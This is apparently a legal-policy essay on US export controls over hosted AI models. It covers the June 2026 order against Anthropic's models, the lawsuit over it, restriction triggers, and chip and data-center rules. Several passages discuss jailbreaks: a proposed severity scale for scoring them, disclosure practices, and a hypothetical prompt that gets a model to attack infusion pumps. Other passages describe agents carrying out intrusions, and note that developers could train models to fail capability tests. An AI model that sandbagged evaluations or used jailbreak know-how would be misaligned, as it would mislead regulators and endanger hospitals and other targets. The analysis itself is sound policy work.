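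The government has not pointed to any such process for Fable or Mythos. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office asked whether the Department had followed it and, if not, what authority it had to skip it. S&P Global reported that Kessler, the head of BIS, testified in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He was describing how BIS handles "is informed" letters in general, which does not explain how the Department met the additional conditions in § 4817.

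The grammar of the provision suggests that an interim control restricts technology officials have already identified. It therefore saves them the time it takes to write a regulation, but not the time it takes to identify the technology. The government might object that an interim control would be useless if officials had to wait for public comments first, since Congress specifically allowed this kind of direct notice. That is a fair point about the provision's purpose, though the grammar supports the other reading.

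The other provision, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, is much faster because BIS does not have to publish a draft or hold a hearing. But it concerns "specific exports" and the risk that they will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries (Russia's GRU, for example).

The government can defend a worldwide requirement by pointing to the word "diversion," which also appears in the provision, since a spy can log in from another country under a false name. Mayer Brown agrees that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding a risk. But if the mere possibility of a false identity is enough, the list of countries hardly limits the provision, because a GRU officer could use one to get nearly anything a company offers online.

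Section 744.22 also made Lutnick's invitation to apply for licenses less useful than it sounded. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's published version, officials review these applications with a "presumption of denial." That makes sense for an application to supply the GRU, but if officials applied it literally, they would also presume they should deny an application for a Canadian engineer at Anthropic.

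The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had another power that fits a hosted model better. In 2021 it extended its rules to cover Americans' support for certain military-intelligence users, whether or not the Americans export anything. Under those rules, BIS could plausibly require a license before Anthropic knowingly let the GRU use Claude, without having to classify that use as a release. BIS could not have used the rules to cut off foreigners in general.

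### Could the President use emergency powers?

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President regulate many dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. It covers transactions as well as exports, so the government would not need to show that using a model releases anything. The Treasury has already used the Act to stop Americans from providing certain cloud-based services to Russia.

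Harvard Law Review nevertheless considers this an even weaker basis for the June order. The closest emergency order, Executive Order 13873, deals with technology that foreign adversaries might exploit, but it is mainly about imports and requires officials to decide which countries or persons are adversaries. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter. A President could avoid these problems by writing a new order specifically for AI services.

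A new order could not remove a limit that Congress wrote into the emergency powers act. The Berman Amendment bars the President from using the act to restrict "informational materials," such as books and films. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the order, argues that Fable and its answers qualify. Harvard Law Review writes that the EAR have no such limit. That is generally true, but § 4817 forbids the Secretary to control technology covered by the same part of the act. The exemption could therefore apply to one of the two provisions that Lutnick cited.

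It is uncertain whether the exemption protects a chatbot. The Treasury's version covers materials that already exist, like a finished book, whereas a model writes each answer in response to a request. The closest comparison may be a research report that a foreign customer commissions from an American.

### Five harder cases

These rules give clearer results in some cases than in others. Suppose first that the Warsaw engineer downloads the weights of an unpublished model from a server in Virginia. The company has exported them, because under the EAR any transmission out of the United States is an export. But since the entry for weights is gone from the control list, the company would probably need a license only if the engineer's employer or intended use triggered a requirement, or if BIS had sent the company a letter.

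A Polish researcher who works on the weights at Anthropic's office in California is a harder case. If weights are technology, showing them to the researcher is probably a deemed export to Poland. Permission to open the file, if never used, is only potential access. BIS said in its 2011 opinion that a cloud provider does not make a deemed export when its foreign network administrator sees controlled technology that a customer has stored. Export Law Blog criticized this reasoning, because a person can make a deemed export simply by giving a foreigner access to technology, without being an exporter in the ordinary sense. The opinion would not help Anthropic much anyway, since the weights are its own, not a customer's. Rozenshtein warns that controls on weights could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needs to fix a dangerous model.

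Suppose instead that the engineer stays in Warsaw and chats with the model. Under BIS's opinions, the company does not export the model. It probably does not export any controlled technology either if the model helps her with a spreadsheet, but it may well do so if the model gives her unpublished instructions for building part of a missile. Whether the company has exported anything therefore depends on what the model tells her, which the company cannot know when it opens her account.

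An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, can do harm through its actions even when its answer to the user contains nothing important. For example, a foreign client could tell an agent on an American server to break into a company in Ohio and shut down its computers, and the agent could succeed and report only "done." Export law focuses on what someone receives, and this client has received no weights, software or technology, so there may be no export at all, although the break-in itself is a crime. If the agent had sent the client its attack code, that would be an export of software.

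The last case is an American who lives in Paris. If the company sends the weights there, it exports them to France, whatever the recipient's citizenship. If the American only chats with the model, that should be no more of an export than it was for the engineer in Warsaw. The June 12 letter complicates this, because it required a license for exports "to any destination worldwide" as well as for access by foreigners. If using a model counts as sending it to the user, the letter required a license for an American in Paris but not for one in Philadelphia. Yet Anthropic described the order as a ban on access by foreign nationals.

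### The bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to items covered by the EAR. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. That inference is reasonable, but BIS's own opinions are better evidence. One chamber's vote in 2026 cannot settle what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has.

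If the bill became law, BIS would no longer need to argue that using a model releases it, but the agency would still have to show that the model is an item covered by the EAR. Section 744.22 would still concern military intelligence in particular countries. The bill was pending on June 30, when Mayer Brown wrote about it. If both chambers don't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

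In June, Representatives John Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer proposed a bill that would make American cloud companies check whether certain foreign customers are using their data centers to train AI models, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026). Providers would have to ask some of the identity questions that BIS had told them in 2009 they could skip. The bill did not yet have a title or number. BIS's November rule on data centers instead covered some remote use by controlling the chips.

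### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic complained mainly about how the government had made its decision. As Loveless observes, both sides accepted that the government may restrict dangerous AI exports. A customer, not Anthropic, asked a court whether there had been an export at all.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225, on June 23. The company asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement (The Next Web, 2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform." Legion argued that the order exceeded both ECRA and the emergency powers act, and that access to a hosted model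 is not a release.

The Commerce Department withdrew the order a week later. No ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026. The government could argue that the court has nothing left to decide, and Legion could reply that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Even if the case continues, Legion would have to overcome ECRA's limits on judicial review.

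## What makes a restriction predictable

If Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have clearer authority over hosted models, but companies still wouldn't know when BIS intended to use it. A developer planning a release needs to know what would trigger a restriction, and so does a firm in Warsaw about to build a product on someone else's model.

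### Six conditions

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller described how law can fail to be predictable. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he imagined a king named Rex who tries to make laws and fails in eight ways. Rex decides each case without rules. He keeps his rules secret, backdates them, or writes them so that nobody can understand them. He issues rules that contradict each other, demands the impossible, changes the rules constantly, and ignores them when he judges his subjects. Fuller thought that a king who failed completely in any one of these ways had made no law at all, rather than bad law. Joseph Raz drew up a similar list in "The Rule of Law and Its Virtue" (1977), starting from the idea that law must be able to guide the people it binds.

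For a restriction on an AI service, six conditions matter most:

- The rule is public.
- It applies only to what people do after officials issue it.
- It covers a class of models or companies, not a named firm.
- A company can tell in advance which side of the line it is on.
- The rule stays put long enough to plan by.
- Officials apply it as written.

The June 12 order required licenses only for future access and did not punish Anthropic for the three days before. It did badly on the other requirements. The public read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained it, and the letter named two models from one company. Anthropic had no published standard to measure itself against. The R Street Institute, a think tank, objected to the lack of criteria and notice. It also objected that the government had left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone although, by the think tank's account, the same jailbreak worked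 there. It added that the President's executive order had ruled out mandatory licensing of frontier models less than two weeks earlier. Fuller would have recognized the contradiction, and also the demand for the impossible, because Anthropic could not sort foreigners from Americans by that evening.

Raz qualifies the third condition, because no government can run on general rules alone. Traffic police give orders to particular drivers, and licensing offices decide particular applications. Raz accepted such orders as long as officials issue them under open, stable and general rules. By that standard, an "is informed" letter to one company is acceptable if the published rule behind it would let a company guess that a letter might come. The provision that Lutnick cited uses the test of "unacceptable risk," which gives a developer very little basis for that guess.

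### Strict and predictable, lenient and unpredictable

Raz also argued that the rule of law is compatible with very bad laws. He compared it to the sharpness of a knife, which makes the knife more effective whether it is used for surgery or murder.

If Congress banned foreigners from using any hosted American model from next January, with no exceptions, the ban could meet all six conditions. The Warsaw firm would know it was losing access and would spend the autumn finding another supplier. By contrast, when Fable 5 came back on July 1, 2026, the firm had full access again, but Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed. The firm could do far more with Fable than it could under the ban, but it was much less able to plan. Many firms would still reasonably prefer the July 1 situation, because they care about what a rule lets them do as well as how predictable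 it is.

### Three possible triggers

A government that wants to put a threshold in writing has to decide what the threshold measures. Hoefer describes two approaches. The first considers whether a model adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools. The second considers only whether the model has a sensitive capability, regardless of who else offers it. A third approach uses a more easily measured proxy, usually the amount of computing power used in training.

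In a hypothetical case, a model called Heron finds flaws in the software that runs hospital infusion pumps, and so do several weaker models that anyone can download.

An added-risk trigger does not restrict Heron if the weaker models find the flaws about as quickly and cheaply. If they need a month and Heron needs ten minutes, Heron adds risk even though they all find the same flaws. A capability trigger restricts Heron and, applied consistently, would restrict the weaker models too, but published weights fall outside the EAR. Officials could therefore block the one model that runs on an American server while the same ability stays available for download. A compute trigger does not take the infusion pumps into account.

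The results change if Heron does:

| Version of Heron | Added risk | Capability | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds only what weaker public models find, after a large training run | Free | Restricted | Restricted |
| Finds the same flaws, after a small training run | Free | Restricted | Free |
| Finds flaws that no public model finds, after a small training run | Restricted | Restricted | Free |
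| The same model a year later, when public models have caught up | Free | Restricted | Free |

Hoefer thinks there are serious arguments for both risk-based approaches. Restricting what everyone can already get burdens American companies and allies and denies a determined adversary almost nothing. But nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof that a model adds something new may act too late. Hoefer also expects agencies to drift toward the capability trigger because it is easier to administer. To judge added risk, officials need to know what models worldwide can currently do.

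The added-risk trigger is awkward for companies because the result depends on what their competitors release. A developer can't know in March what will be public in June. This uncertainty mostly favors the developer, since published models rarely disappear and a model that adds no risk today will probably add none next year. The trigger's main weakness as a safeguard is that the point of comparison rises as better models are published. If each new model is only slightly better than the best public one, no single release adds much risk, yet after ten releases the public has a model that officials would never have allowed in one step. Officials could prevent this by comparing every model with what was available on a fixed date, but the longer they kept that date, the more the test would resemble a capability trigger.

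Both triggers also depend on tests, and test results can change with the tools a model is given. The consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness, meaning software wrapped around a model to help it work through a task, then closed the gap. A rule that restricts models above a certain score would therefore have to specify the tools as well, and a company's model could cross the threshold because someone outside the company wrote a better harness. Companies have trouble even with thresholds they set for themselves. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that setting and evaluating cyber thresholds "can be challenging."

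Training compute avoids these problems because a company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts, and no competitor can change the figure. But as the third row of the table shows, a compute trigger can miss the model that officials should worry about. It is better suited to deciding which models the government tests than which it restricts.

It is unclear which trigger the government used in June. An official told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. The official seems to have had some level of capability in mind, but nobody has published that level. Hoefer points out that the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI can already evaluate frontier models, but that no published standard links their findings to restrictions.

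### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The most detailed attempt at part of such a standard came from the industry. When Fable returned, Anthropic complained that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. It said it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, and outlined four criteria. A fuller draft, which followed within days and which IT Brief New Zealand covered on July 4, sets out a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

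An assessor scores a jailbreak on four things, as Anthropic explains:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
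- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, scores 0.

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor records CJS-0 and stops. Otherwise, the four scores add up to a provisional level, which the assessor may raise but never lower. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous enough on its own, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and other known jailbreaks that increase the harm when combined with this one.

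Suppose a researcher in Kraków finds a prompt that makes Heron write working attacks on many brands of infusion pump, which no public model can do. The prompt would save expert attackers months, so the capability gain is 4. Breadth is high, and so is ease of weaponization, because anyone who can paste the prompt can make it work on the first try. But the researcher took four months to find it and has told only Heron's developer, so discoverability is 0, which lowers the total. If someone then posts the prompt on a public forum, discoverability rises to the maximum and the level may rise too, although Heron hasn't changed. If free models can write the same attacks two years later, a new assessment would stop at capability gain and result in CJS-0, even if hospitals have never replaced their pumps.

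Anthropic's example of this last effect is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0. The scale therefore measures added risk. On Anthropic's own evidence, the Amazon jailbreak that led to the June order would probably have rated at or near the bottom, because weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Officials could have disputed that rating by showing that the technique unlocked more than Amazon's examples, and the two sides could at least have settled that question by testing.

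Assessors can only revise a score upward. This makes sense for safety, but it means a developer can predict only the lowest level a jailbreak will get.

### Who scores, and what follows from a score

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support the new scale but worry about who will apply it. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers before release. They write that companies grade the findings themselves, often by rubrics that outsiders can't see, and have a motive to understate severity because they like to boast of models that withstand attack. Anthropic, for example, runs a separate program that offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, and it judges submissions by its "sole criteria and discretion."

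The companies that officials would be regulating wrote the scale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares this to software vendors maintaining their own system for scoring vulnerabilities. The rule that zero capability gain ends the assessment matches the defense Anthropic had just used for Fable. Anyone who cares about added risk would want a similar rule, and the developers probably know more about jailbreaks than anyone else. But their conflict of interest is a reason to let outsiders set the weights, or at least rescore the companies' cases.

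A rival proposal, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), would have CAISI and the National Security Agency do the scoring. CNAS, a Washington think tank, published it four days before Anthropic's outline. The agencies would judge how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the material it unlocks is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce it. These criteria all overlap with the industry's scale, but CNAS adds "depth", meaning whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or an agent carrying out a long task by itself. The addition is useful because a jailbreak that keeps working while an agent runs for hours can do more damage than one that produces a single bad answer.

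Neither proposal ties a score to a restriction. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. CNAS lists possible responses, from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities to cutting off public access, and recommends stronger ones for higher risks, but doesn't match them to specific scores. A developer that knows it has a CJS-3 jailbreak therefore still can't predict whether the Commerce Department will send a letter.

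The history of software security is a reason for some caution about closing that gap with a simple table. For nearly two decades, companies and agencies have rated software flaws from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic cites as a model. Resilient Cyber reports that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing its repair deadlines on those scores. They measured how bad a flaw could be in theory, but not whether anyone was exploiting it or whether the affected machine was exposed. The jailbreak scale similarly leaves out how an AI model is deployed. Resilient Cyber notes that the same technique matters much more in a model that can operate a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot.

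A scale for jailbreaks also can't measure uses that a developer hasn't blocked. Anthropic's partners could do many things with Mythos 5 that a Fable user could not do without a jailbreak. And developers change what they block. In June, getting Fable 5 to look for vulnerabilities counted as a way around its safeguards. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Fable 5.1, announced that everyone could now use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, so some of what Amazon's researchers did in June would no longer count as a jailbreak. The same document reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak and links to the framework.

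### When a rule is worth writing

Lawyers call a fixed compute threshold a rule and "unacceptable risk" a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguished the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, as with a speed limit of 90 kilometers an hour. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed," gets its content afterward, when a judge decides whether a particular driver was reasonable.

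Rules generally cost more to write, because someone has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards cost more to use, because every driver has to guess what a judge will think and the judge has to work it out each time. In a simplified version of Kaplow's comparison, let *R* be the extra cost of writing the rule, *n* the number of times someone has to apply the law, *s* the cost of applying a standard once, and *r* the cost of applying a rule once. The rule is cheaper overall when

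*R* < *n* × (*s* − *r*).

Suppose BIS had to spend an extra $2 million to work out a good threshold for hosted models, and the threshold cut what a developer spends on lawyers and testers before each release from $300,000 to $50,000. The rule would pay for itself after eight releases. It would also help the thousands of businesses abroad that have to guess whether a model will still be available next month. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires, and compliance is presumably what a government wants from a security measure.

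The calculation reverses if each new generation of models brings a danger that the old threshold misses, because BIS then has to pay the $2 million again every few months and spread the cost over fewer releases. This is the best economic argument for leaving the law vague. The more common argument, that AI is too complicated for rules, is weaker. Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when its content is decided, so a rule can be very detailed and a standard can be as short as "unacceptable risk".

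Standards can also become rules over time. Once a judge has explained why driving at 110 on a wet road was unreasonable, later drivers know more about what the standard requires. Hoefer expects AI enforcement decisions to accumulate in a similar way into a framework that nobody planned. But a precedent guides people only if they know the reasons for it. Lutnick withheld the facts behind his letter, so other developers learned that the Commerce Department could take a model offline, but little about what would lead it to do so.

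### The case against clear rules

A company that knows exactly where a restriction begins can design its model to stay just outside it. It can stop training just below a compute threshold. If the rule uses a capability test, it can train the model to fail the listed tasks or withhold its best harness until the test is over. Sometimes this is harmless or even good. If a developer removes a model's ability to write exploits to avoid needing a license, the rule has worked. Avoidance is a problem when the rule measures a poor proxy for the danger, so that a model can fall outside the restriction and still be dangerous.

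One remedy is to make the line a *safe harbor*. BIS could promise not to restrict a model without notice if its developer had given the government early access, fixed serious jailbreaks within a set time and kept certain safeguards running. It would judge everyone else by a less precise standard. Companies would still do only what the list required, but this is less worrying than gaming a number because the list consists of precautions. The harder problem is that officials would want an exception for dangers they hadn't foreseen, and the wider the exception, the less developers could rely on the promise.

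Wherever a rule draws the line, some companies won't be able to tell which side they are on. They can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, as the cloud company did in 2009, and others benefit too if BIS publishes its answer. But an opinion covers only the facts in the request, and a developer may not have those facts until it has finished and tested its model. Opinions also give little protection. The ones on cloud software did not keep Anthropic's models online in June. An opinion would be worth planning around only if BIS bound itself to give notice before departing from it.

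Thresholds become outdated quickly in this field. A scheduled review, say every six months, would let officials change them on dates known in advance, which businesses handle fairly well. But this schedule would still leave some models wrongly restricted or wrongly exempt for months at a time, and Booz Allen's experience suggests that a ranking may not last even that long. More frequent reviews would reduce these errors but give companies less time to plan.

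Secrecy is a more difficult objection. If the government published a list of the capabilities that worry it, an adversary would learn what to look for, and perhaps which American systems are weakest. Officials could publish a general test and put the details in a classified annex that only employees with security clearances could read. That might work for a handful of large developers, but it would not help a start-up with no cleared staff or the firm in Warsaw, which would be bound by details they could not read. The annex should therefore be as short as possible, and the public part should at least state which models the rule covers and what happens to customers' access if officials restrict one.

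Finally, some emergencies won't be on any list. If officials learn that a model may be helping people break into American hospitals' computer systems, they shouldn't have to wait for a rulemaking. They can act immediately by imposing a restriction that lapses after a fixed period unless they publish a reason to extend it. Lutnick imposed the June 12 order "until further notice." A 14-day limit would have expired on June 26, the day he began to ease the restriction on Mythos 5 and left Fable 5 offline, and he would have had to publish a reason for that choice. An expiry date can't undo the losses of the first two weeks, however, and if officials are allowed to renew a restriction with a stock sentence about national security, they will soon learn to do so.

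## Published rules for computing power and model weights

The June order was a letter to one company. Governments have also published general rules for chips, rented computing power and model weights. Three recent ones state many of their limits in numbers: the American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the American data center rule of November 2026, and a Chinese draft of October 2026. Numerical limits help a company see where it stands under a rule, but they don't guarantee that it can plan around the rule. The Diffusion Rule, for example, had a threshold for nearly everything, but the US government never enforced it.

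### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on January 15, 2025, five days before it left office. Until then, sellers had needed licenses to ship advanced chips to certain countries, and to certain buyers elsewhere. The Diffusion Rule made the requirement worldwide and then loosened it according to where the chips were going. Commentators usually describe the result as three tiers:

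- **Close partners.** Buyers in 18 countries, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could mostly get chips without a license.
- **Arms-embargoed countries.** The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would deny applications for China and the other countries in this group, and for Macau.
- **Everyone else, including Poland.** BIS would approve applications until a country had used up its allocation, and then deny them, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained in *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. The allocation was 790,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) per country through 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

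The engineer's firm in Warsaw could have planned around this fairly easily. A buyer in the middle group could import up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license and without using any of Poland's allocation. Planning was harder for a company wanting to build a very large data center in Poland, because it could look up the country's allocation but couldn't know how much of it other buyers would have used by the time it applied. It could instead seek a special authorization for data center operators, which had its own limits and security conditions.

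The rule also put model weights on the control list for the first time, under ECCN 4E091. The entry covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), so a developer could have told years ahead which of its models would need a license. Because the entry covered copies of the weights, a developer would have needed a license to put such a model on a Polish company's server. Under BIS's earlier view of hosted software, it would not have needed one to let the company's staff send the model prompts.

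BIS gave exporters until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until January 2026 for the rest. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Companies that had spent four months preparing had wasted much of the effort and were worse off than those that had bet on the new administration dropping the rule.

### Eighteen months on the books

BIS published the rule that removed the earlier one from the Code of Federal Regulations on November 19, 2026. Commentators often date the end of the earlier rule from May 2025, when BIS announced what it called a rescission in a press release. But an agency can remove text from the Code only by publishing another rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal.

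| Date | What BIS did | Text in the regulations afterward |
|---|---|---|
| January 15, 2025 | Published the Diffusion Rule | The worldwide chip requirement and the entry for weights |
| May 13, 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the rule | Unchanged |
| May 31, 2026 | Explained which older requirement it still enforced | Unchanged |
| November 19, 2026 | Formally rescinded the rule | A few surviving provisions, including a license exception for chip manufacturing |

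BIS could have suspended the Diffusion Rule properly, as it did with another rule later in 2025. That rule, published in September, extended restrictions on listed companies to firms in which they owned at least half. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) identified the affected parts of the regulations and stayed the changes from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026. Exporters could therefore see exactly which text was suspended and for how long, whereas for the Diffusion Rule they had only the announcement.

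Since November 2023, sellers had needed a license to ship advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even if the company itself was in Warsaw. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule moved that requirement into the same section as its new worldwide license requirement. When BIS then announced that it wouldn't enforce the new requirements, exporters couldn't tell whether the old one still applied. Wise, Leonard and Young of the law firm Crowell describe this uncertainty in *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

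BIS settled the question a year later, stating in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it was still enforcing the old requirement. So in the autumn of 2025 a seller could ship chips to a Polish-owned firm in Warsaw without the license the regulations required, but it needed a license to ship the same chips to a Chinese-owned firm there. Both requirements came from the same paragraph of the regulations. Wise, Leonard and Young advise companies that may have got this wrong to consider reporting themselves.

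Even a seller that read the announcement correctly had only BIS's assurance that it wouldn't be punished. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties for an export violation, so a later administration could in theory have sought penalties for shipments made during the pause. An exporter would have had a good defense, since BIS had publicly said it wasn't enforcing the rule, but a bank lending money for a data center would presumably prefer not to rely on that defense.

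ECCN 4E091, the entry for advanced model weights, was still on the control list when Lutnick sent his letter to Anthropic on June 12, 2026, but BIS did not enforce it. The regulations contained nothing about foreigners using a hosted model, which the Commerce Department was about to stop, so a developer that read them closely that morning would have prepared for the wrong restriction.

### The November 2026 rule on data centers

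BIS replaced the Diffusion Rule with narrower controls. The main one requires data centers to get a license before providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from arms-embargoed countries. A Polish subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese for this purpose.

Companies knew that a rule of this kind was coming. The House had passed a bill on remote access in January, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were completing the text. But companies couldn't know the threshold. BIS put the rule on public display on November 16, and it took effect three days later. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule ran to 132 pages and that the Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) to skip prior notice and comment.

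The rule may also be harder to interpret because of who wrote it. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Exporters often rely on BIS's past opinions to guess how it will interpret a new rule, and those opinions may be a poorer guide when other officials wrote the text.

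### How many chips reach the threshold?

TPP combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The calculation uses whichever precision gives the highest result, and leaves out a shortcut called sparsity, which roughly doubles the speeds that Nvidia advertises. Without it, Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and

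12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96.

A data center crosses the threshold when it provides a Chinese company with 758 H200s, or about 95 standard servers of eight chips each. This count is consistent with a January 2026 rule in which BIS gave the H200 as an example of a chip below 21,000 TPP. If each chip were rated at 21,000 TPP, 572 would be enough to cross the threshold.

With Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, the threshold is 334 chips. An operator can therefore cross it by upgrading its hardware, without renting out more chips. Suppose a data center in Warsaw provides a Beijing company with 400 H200s, or about 6.3 million TPP. If it replaces them one for one with B200s, the total rises to 14.4 million and a license becomes necessary. The operator can foresee this only if its hardware buyers talk to its export compliance staff.

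The threshold is low for a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from training the most advanced models. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 758 H200s would take more than five years to perform the 10^26 operations that the Diffusion Rule used to identify advanced models. They could train a smaller model, adapt an existing one, or run one for many users much sooner. BIS says it wants to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models, and the threshold makes more sense for the second aim.

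### Linked sites and new customers

BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centers," so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several linked buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a Beijing company rents 400 H200s in Warsaw and another 400 in Gdańsk, neither site reaches the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, but together they provide about 12.7 million. The operator needs a license only if the sites are linked.

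That distinction is less precise than the number. Most operators connect their sites somehow, and they may reasonably disagree about when connected sites form a unified whole. The distinction also gives operators a reason to redesign their networks. Morrison Foerster suggests that they consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest, and sending BIS comments on how it adds sites together. Separation might satisfy the rule while leaving a Chinese customer with the same number of chips, although the chips would be harder to use together to train one large model.

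The obligation also stays with the chips. Suppose a Polish operator bought 1,000 H200s in 2025 for local hospitals, and in 2027 the hospitals leave and a Beijing company wants to rent them all. Although the chips never move, BIS treats the new use as requiring a license, and the operator has to apply for it, even if it bought the chips secondhand and never dealt with the American seller. The requirement still applies if the operator builds the chips into a Polish-made machine, because BIS has removed the usual allowance for foreign goods that contain only a small share of American parts.

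Operators therefore have to know their customers much better than before. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires "robust due diligence," including on indirect ownership. An operator can't protect itself by not asking questions, because knowledge under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) includes awareness that something is highly probable.

BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. A Chinese retailer could go on renting 2,000 H200s in Warsaw to recommend shoes, but the operator would need a license if the retailer used them to develop a chatbot. The exception exempts a large and mostly harmless business, but it is awkward for operators that rent out bare machines, because they don't normally see what their customers run.

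Some of these terms may change. The rule already binds companies, but BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five that now need licenses for nearly all advanced chips. An operator that signs a three-year contract for 11 million TPP today is under the threshold but can't be sure it will stay under it.

### Ninety days for existing operators

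Operators that already had large Chinese customers on November 19 must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions." BIS will consider applications case by case.

Ninety days is better than the few hours Anthropic had, but operators must obtain a license in that time, not just apply for one, and BIS's licensing process can take 90 days or more. An operator that spent December working out who owned its customers could apply in early January and still miss the deadline. Operators also can't wait to see how BIS responds to objections, because the comment period ends 29 days before the deadline. BIS could have solved most of these problems by letting operators continue while a timely application was pending.

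### Did the rule change the past?

In the rule, BIS also made assertions about the legal status of remote access that data centers had given Chinese-headquartered companies before November. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable." Operators could face large penalties for business they did years ago if that access already required a license; otherwise, they only have to change what they do next.

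American law treats these two kinds of burden differently. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an agency can't make retroactive rules unless Congress has clearly given it that power, and ECRA doesn't obviously do so. But as Justice Antonin Scalia explained in a separate opinion, a rule isn't retroactive in this sense merely because it reduces the value of an earlier investment. A new emissions limit can make an old factory worthless without making its past emissions illegal. Under the 90-day deadline, an operator may likewise lose a contract it signed in 2025, but BIS doesn't punish it for having signed.

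To apply the requirement to past conduct, BIS would have to argue that it was only clarifying existing law, which its own record makes difficult. Wiley concludes from the 2009 and 2014 opinions that American controls didn't bar this kind of remote access before November. BIS also calls the requirement a "new control" in the rule, although it adds that the control is a "logical extension" of existing ones.

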